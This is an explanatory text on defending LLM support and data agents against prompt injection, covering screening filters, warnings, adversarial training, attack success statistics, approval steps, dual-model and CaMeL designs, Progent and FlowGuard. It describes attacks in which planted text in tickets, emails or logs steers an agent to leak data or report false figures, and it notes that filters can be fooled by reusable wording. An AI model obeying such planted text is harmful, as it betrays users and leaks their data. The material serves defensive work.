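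A minimum group size, such as ten customers, fails in the refund example because both totals cover thousands of people. It works better if the shop also fixes the groups in advance. Analysts might see weekly refund totals for ten regions, each with many customers, but couldn't leave out a city. They could no longer choose groups that differ by one person, but they also couldn't check whether a faulty product caused refunds in one town.

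Differential privacy allows more flexible questions by adding random noise to each answer. The aim is that the answer should be almost as likely whether or not any one customer is in the data. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one customer, and any set of possible answers S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise. Suppose the shop counts at most 500 in refunds per customer, so adding or removing one customer changes the total by at most 500. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked, bell-like curve, with a scale of 500 ÷ ε. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 707, which is 0.8% of the shop's total refunds of 84,310, so the analyst still gets a useful figure.

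If the analyst then asks for the total without the small city, that answer gets its own noise. The difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of about 1,000, which hides the customer's refund of 120. The noise also makes a city with ten customers and 900 in refunds nearly impossible to study, because it is almost as large as the city's total.

The shop must also limit the total ε that an analyst can use, since someone who asks the same question many times can average out the noise. Under the simplest accounting, the values of ε for separate questions add up. If a total of ε = 1 were split equally among all 301 queries, the noise in each answer would have a standard deviation of about 213,000, two and a half times the shop's actual refunds.

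A misled model can't remove the noise if a separate service adds it and the model can't reach the data any other way. But a support employee needs the exact amount of a caller's refund, so the shop would still need a different role for that work.

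## Keeping untrusted text from steering the model

Database permissions limit what a misled model can do, but they don't stop planted text from misleading it. Some developers use filters, warnings and training to try to make models less likely to follow such text. Others redesign the application so the text has less influence over what the application does. Filters and warnings are a natural place to start because they are much easier to add to an existing assistant.

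### Screening what the model reads

LangShield's query checking and rewriting could not stop answer manipulation, in which a chatbot reads a poisoned row and repeats it to other users. Pedro and colleagues therefore added a screening step that inspects the rows before the chatbot's own model receives them. A small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection checks each row first. If it finds nothing, GPT-3.5 reads the rows with the user's question, writes a sentence of reasoning and classifies whether they contain an attack. The request stops if either model detects an attack.

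Detection improves greatly when the model receives the question and has to write down its reasoning. In a test without the small classifier, GPT-3.5 caught 55% of 60 malicious prompts when it received only the rows, 88% when it also received the question, and 100% when it also had to write down its reasoning. Rebuff, a general-purpose injection detector, caught 78% with the same model.

The complete screening system caught 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 malicious prompts, so about five got through. If every attempt had a 0.45% chance of success, independent of all the others, an attacker would need 154 attempts for an even chance of getting one past the filter:

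1 − 0.9955^154 ≈ 0.50

Real attempts aren't independent. A filter will usually classify the same text the same way, so sending one blocked ticket 154 times achieves little, while an attacker who finds wording that passes can reuse it. Attackers also learn from their failures, but the 1,120 prompts came from the hired analysts' attacks on applications without this filter, plus variations that a language model wrote. They therefore don't show how well the filter resists someone trying to fool it.

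The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The simple formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some targets were much harder than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones kept failing.

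LangShield's filter raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results. However, GPT-4 wrote those results, and with a sample of that size the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Real customers also write things that look suspicious, such as "please ignore my last message". If an alarm stops the whole request, a single crude attack among the shop's 800 recent tickets could prevent employees from getting any answer about the week's complaints. It would be better to leave out the suspicious ticket and tell the employee.

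Filters can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested three injection detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. The detectors missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The researchers suggest that such detectors work well only on data similar to their training examples.

A filter that looks for instructions will pass a false statement that contains none. For example, a customer's false claim that a parcel never arrived looks the same as an honest complaint.

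### Warnings around query results

Supabase put warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands inside the rows. It tested the warnings with less capable models, which are more likely to follow injected commands, to make sure the attack failed on them too. The warnings reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Shi and colleagues tested similar ideas on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. One method put markers around the user's request and told the agent to obey only the text between them. Another repeated the request after each tool result, and a third told the agent to disregard all other commands. None reduced the attack success rate much. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may follow such warnings more reliably. But a warning about commands does not address false information, such as a false delivery date.

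### Training models to resist

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The model under attack learns to resist planted instructions while still completing the user's task.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a matching attack success rate of 3.77% for Sol. The rate for Astra is therefore 0.21%, or about one attack in 476. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by users to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train the model and to test it, so an attacker with a different style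 might succeed more often.

Anthropic's system cards report results for different settings. The table combines VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, its later figures for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's figures for Opus 5 in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last two rows are from Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several laboratories and publishes its own comparison, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

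| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
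| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's own comparison, within 15 attempts | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's own comparison, within 15 attempts | 94.3% |

The same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to attack in another, as Opus 4.6 was. The coding results don't show that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.6, because the tests and attackers may have differed. A shop should look for a test that resembles its own assistant, but none of these tests involves a support database.

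The choice of model matters. Gray Swan generally found open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, easier to manipulate than closed ones. Nemotron is open-weight, as is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7%. If the shop ran either model to save money or keep its data in-house, it would need to rely much more on the other defences in this section.

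Some of the protection comes from software around the model. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. A developer who uses the same model in their own application may not get those safeguards.

These tests mostly measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source. They provide much less evidence about whether it believes a false figure, which it can do without abandoning the user's task.

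### Asking for approval

An application can also ask a person or a second model to approve an action before carrying it out, but researchers have got harmful actions past approval steps in published tests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives some reasons why people miss attacks. A user who isn't a programmer can't easily judge a system command, an attacker can make a harmful command look innocent, and an email can carry private data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

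Approving every step is also impractical for a database agent, because each question and each new query adds more approval requests. Approval is more useful for rare actions that the reviewer can understand. An employee can reasonably check "refund 120 to the customer on order 4417", provided the application builds that message from the actual tool call instead of letting the model write it.

A reviewing model can handle more requests than a human reviewer, but the same planted text that misleads the agent may mislead it too. Showing it only the user's request and the proposed action reduces this risk but gives it less information about why the agent proposed the action. Either kind of reviewer may miss false evidence. For example, a reviewer may approve a refund if the ticket contains a false claim that the parcel never arrived and nobody checks the delivery record.

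### Writing the analysis before reading the data

The defences above lower the odds of a successful attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* assumes that some attacks will still fool the model. Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six ways to build an application on this principle, all of which limit the agent's freedom.

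| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Lead to the wrong choice if it is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, and another step combines the answers | Change the answer for its own document |
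| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change what the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before outside data arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its final reply | Affect the steps before the message is gone |

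The database analyst shows both the strength and the drawback of this approach. Suppose an analyst at the shop asks for a chart of the products with the most refunds this month.

1. The model receives the question and the names of the tables and columns, but no rows.
2. It writes an SQL query for the data and a Python program that adds up the refunds and draws the chart.
3. The database runs the query, and ordinary software passes the rows to the program in a sandbox.
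4. The program produces the chart, which goes to the analyst without passing through the model.

If a courier has planted an instruction in a delivery note, the program handles it as a string of characters. No model reads the note, so the instruction can't change the query or the code. This is close to the separation that parameterised queries provide, because the query and the code are complete before the data arrives.

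The separation holds only if the program never runs text from the database as code and the model never reads the chart to decide whether it needs another query. The table and column descriptions also have to be trustworthy, since the model reads them before it writes anything. The shop's developers write these themselves, but a company that lets outsiders upload files with their own column names would let in untrusted text at the first step. The design also doesn't protect against a malicious analyst, who can put instructions in the question. The database role and the sandbox therefore still need narrow limits.

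The main drawback is that the model can't use the results to correct its query. Suppose some old orders record a refund as "refunded" and newer ones as "refund paid". A normal data agent might detect that the total looks too low, inspect a few rows and fix the query. This one writes the query only once, so the analyst has to notice the problem.

False data also gets through. If somebody enters a fake refund of 5,000, the program will report 89,310 instead of 84,310. The design also removes a possible safeguard, because a model reading the rows might have flagged such a large refund. The program can check for unusual values only if the model included that check when writing it.

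The shop's original question, about the week's most common complaint, needs a different pattern because a model has to read the tickets. Map-reduce would give each of the 800 tickets to a separate model with no tools. Each model could return only one category from a fixed list, such as "late delivery" or "damaged goods", and ordinary software would count the answers. If the counts were 310 late deliveries and 260 damaged goods, a planted instruction could change the category of its own ticket but not the ranking. An attacker would have to file 51 false complaints to put damaged goods first, and those would work without any planted instructions. One drawback is that the fixed list hides new problems, which would all be counted as "other".

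A fixed plan suits some jobs poorly. The repair agents in LogJack, for example, have to read a log before they can choose a command to fix the fault. If they can choose any command after reading it, untrusted text in the log can steer that choice, but limiting them to a list of safe repairs makes them less useful when something unexpected fails.

### Separating planning from reading

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more flexible. It uses a planning model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a separate model without tools to process that text. Ordinary software passes information between them. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to answer ticket 812, in which a customer asks where a parcel is.

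1. The planning model asks the reading model to find the order number in the ticket. The software stores the answer under a label, `$ORDER`.
2. The planning model asks for the status of `$ORDER`. The software fills in the number and stores the result as `$STATUS`, without showing either value to the planning model.
3. The planning model asks the reading model to draft a reply from the ticket and `$STATUS`.
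4. The software stores the draft as `$REPLY` and sends it to the customer when the planning model calls the reply tool.

The label keeps the ticket's text out of the planning model's context window. An attacker who manipulates the reading model can't add a query for the secret keys, because the reading model can't make queries. But the attacker can still change the order number or write a false reply. The status tool should therefore return only orders that belong to the customer who filed the ticket. The reading model should also receive no private data that the reply doesn't need, because it could include that data in the draft.

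CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the idea further by having the model write a program for the whole task. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". For a delivery question, a program in this style might be:

```
ticket = read_ticket(812)
order = reading_model("find the order number", ticket)
status = order_status(order, ticket.customer)
send_reply(ticket, status)
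```

The employee's request sets the order of the steps, so nothing in the ticket can add a fifth step. This version also sends the order status directly from the database to the customer, so the reading model cannot write a misleading reply. If the planted text makes that model choose the wrong order number, the customer gets either the status of another of their own orders or an error.

However, the program has to anticipate what the ticket will contain. If customer 812 wants a refund, this program will still send a delivery status. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness and requires changes to its internal design. Supabase recommends CaMeL to companies that run the whole application, including the model. A developer who uses somebody else's coding assistant usually can't rebuild it this way.

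CaMeL keeps untrusted data from changing the program, but the data can still be wrong. If someone has falsely marked a parcel as delivered, the program will report that it was delivered.

### Rules for tool calls

Progent puts a checkpoint between an agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. Each task has a list of rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and blocks any they don't allow. For a question about this week's complaints, the rules might permit reading tickets filed since Monday but not writing replies.

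Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's task and updates them as the agent learns more. The same planted text could also mislead the model that updates the rules, so Progent compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold. If the new rules permit calls that the old ones blocked, the update needs approval. Progent applies an update automatically if it only removes permissions.

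Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the updater proposes tools for reading emails and using Slack, and the user approves. When the agent finds the recipient's Slack name, the updater restricts Slack messages to that person, a change that needs no approval. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the updater follows it and proposes adding the email-sending tool, the solver detects the extra permission, and the user can refuse.

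With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results are strong given that every request for wider permissions was approved, as might happen with a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which should make it easier for users to take each request seriously.

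Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Reviewers might also struggle to tell them apart unless they already know which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that rules written by hand can also contain mistakes, and warns that planted text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver makes such a change visible, but this protects the user only if someone rejects the change.

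Progent can't evaluate the meaning of an allowed call. The rule for Alice's task specifies the recipient of the Slack message but allows any text, so a planted email could put a false claim in the summary. Similarly, a false figure can mislead an agent that makes only permitted queries. Progent doesn't address attacks that change only the agent's written answer. When users add it as a proxy without changing the agent's code, tools built into the agent can bypass it.

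### Tracking where the data came from

The design patterns mostly control what the model does, whereas *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes controlling which data reaches it. It argues that fixed patterns limit an agent to queries developers have prepared, and that agents should be able to ask any question without accidentally reading malicious text. The objection is fair for an action selector but overstates the problem with the database analyst above, which can write any query the login permits. However, that model can't read the answer and decide what to ask next, which is a serious loss for open-ended analysis.

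Their alternative is data flow control, which follows each piece of data through a query. Let D be the database, Q(D) the result of a query, and v ⇝ o mean that a stored value v contributed to a result row o. The rule for keeping planted text out of the prompt is:

∀o ∈ Q(D), ∀v ∈ D: (v ⇝ o) ⇒ ¬Unsanitized(v)

The rule is that no result row may depend on a value that hasn't passed a safety check. In FlowGuard, an early system, every table has a column that records whether each row has passed. New text from users and agents starts as unchecked, and a person or an automatic check can change that status. The database leaves out any result that depends on an unchecked row. Because it rewrites each query to include the rule, an agent developer can't forget to apply it. In early tests with a different rule, rewriting queries added almost no time to most of them.

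Deciding whether a support ticket is safe is difficult. A pattern check can confirm that an order number contains only digits, but no simple pattern separates a safe complaint from a malicious one. Employees could read all 800 of the week's tickets, which would defeat the purpose of the assistant, or the shop could use a screening model and accept that it will miss some attacks. FlowGuard would reliably enforce the screening model's decisions whether or not they were correct.

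The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. One unchecked order is enough to remove a refund total for thousands of orders, even though a total can't carry an instruction. Marking individual columns instead of whole rows would help, since an amount column is much safer than a delivery note.

FlowGuard currently checks one query at a time, so it may miss an agent copying unchecked text into a new table, summarising it with another tool and reading the summary later. The researchers describe following data through several steps as an open problem. It becomes harder when the data leaves the database, because web tools and operating systems keep different kinds of records. A checked value can also be false, since a check that looks only at format would accept a fake refund of 5,000 as a valid number.

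### Testing the shop against the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for deciding how much freedom an agent can have. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

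Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work without supervision. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing data as well as sending it out, so it also covers attacks that only delete data.

The shop's support assistant has all three properties if it reads tickets, looks up customers and orders, and sends replies. Meta suggests removing the first from an email agent by accepting only messages from trusted senders, but a public help desk has to read messages from strangers. Removing access to the customers and orders tables wouldn't fully remove the second if the assistant can still read everyone's tickets, because those contain private information too.

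That leaves the third. The assistant could read tickets, look up orders and draft a reply, which an employee would check and send. Its database role would have no write access, and the application would have to stop the draft from loading images or opening links, since either could send data out before the employee approves anything. This version satisfies the rule, but an employee has to spend time on every reply.

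Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For example, an agent can browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The shop could do something similar for general questions. A session could read public product pages first, then compare them with internal sales figures once it has no way to send anything out. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web stays in the context window.

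Meta doesn't claim that the Rule of Two prevents every kind of harm. It recommends combining the rule with least privilege and warns that people may confirm an action without thinking. It also warns that an agent that follows the rule can still give misleading answers. For example, a planted document could make a read-only data agent at the shop report the wrong refund total, even if the agent satisfied the rule. This kind of attack often worked on the commercial data agents.

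For important figures, the shop can decide in advance that the orders table overrides any document and have ordinary software calculate the total. For replies, the application can take the order record directly from the database and show it to the employee next to the draft. The employee can then catch a false delivery date that came from a ticket, but not one that somebody entered in the order record.
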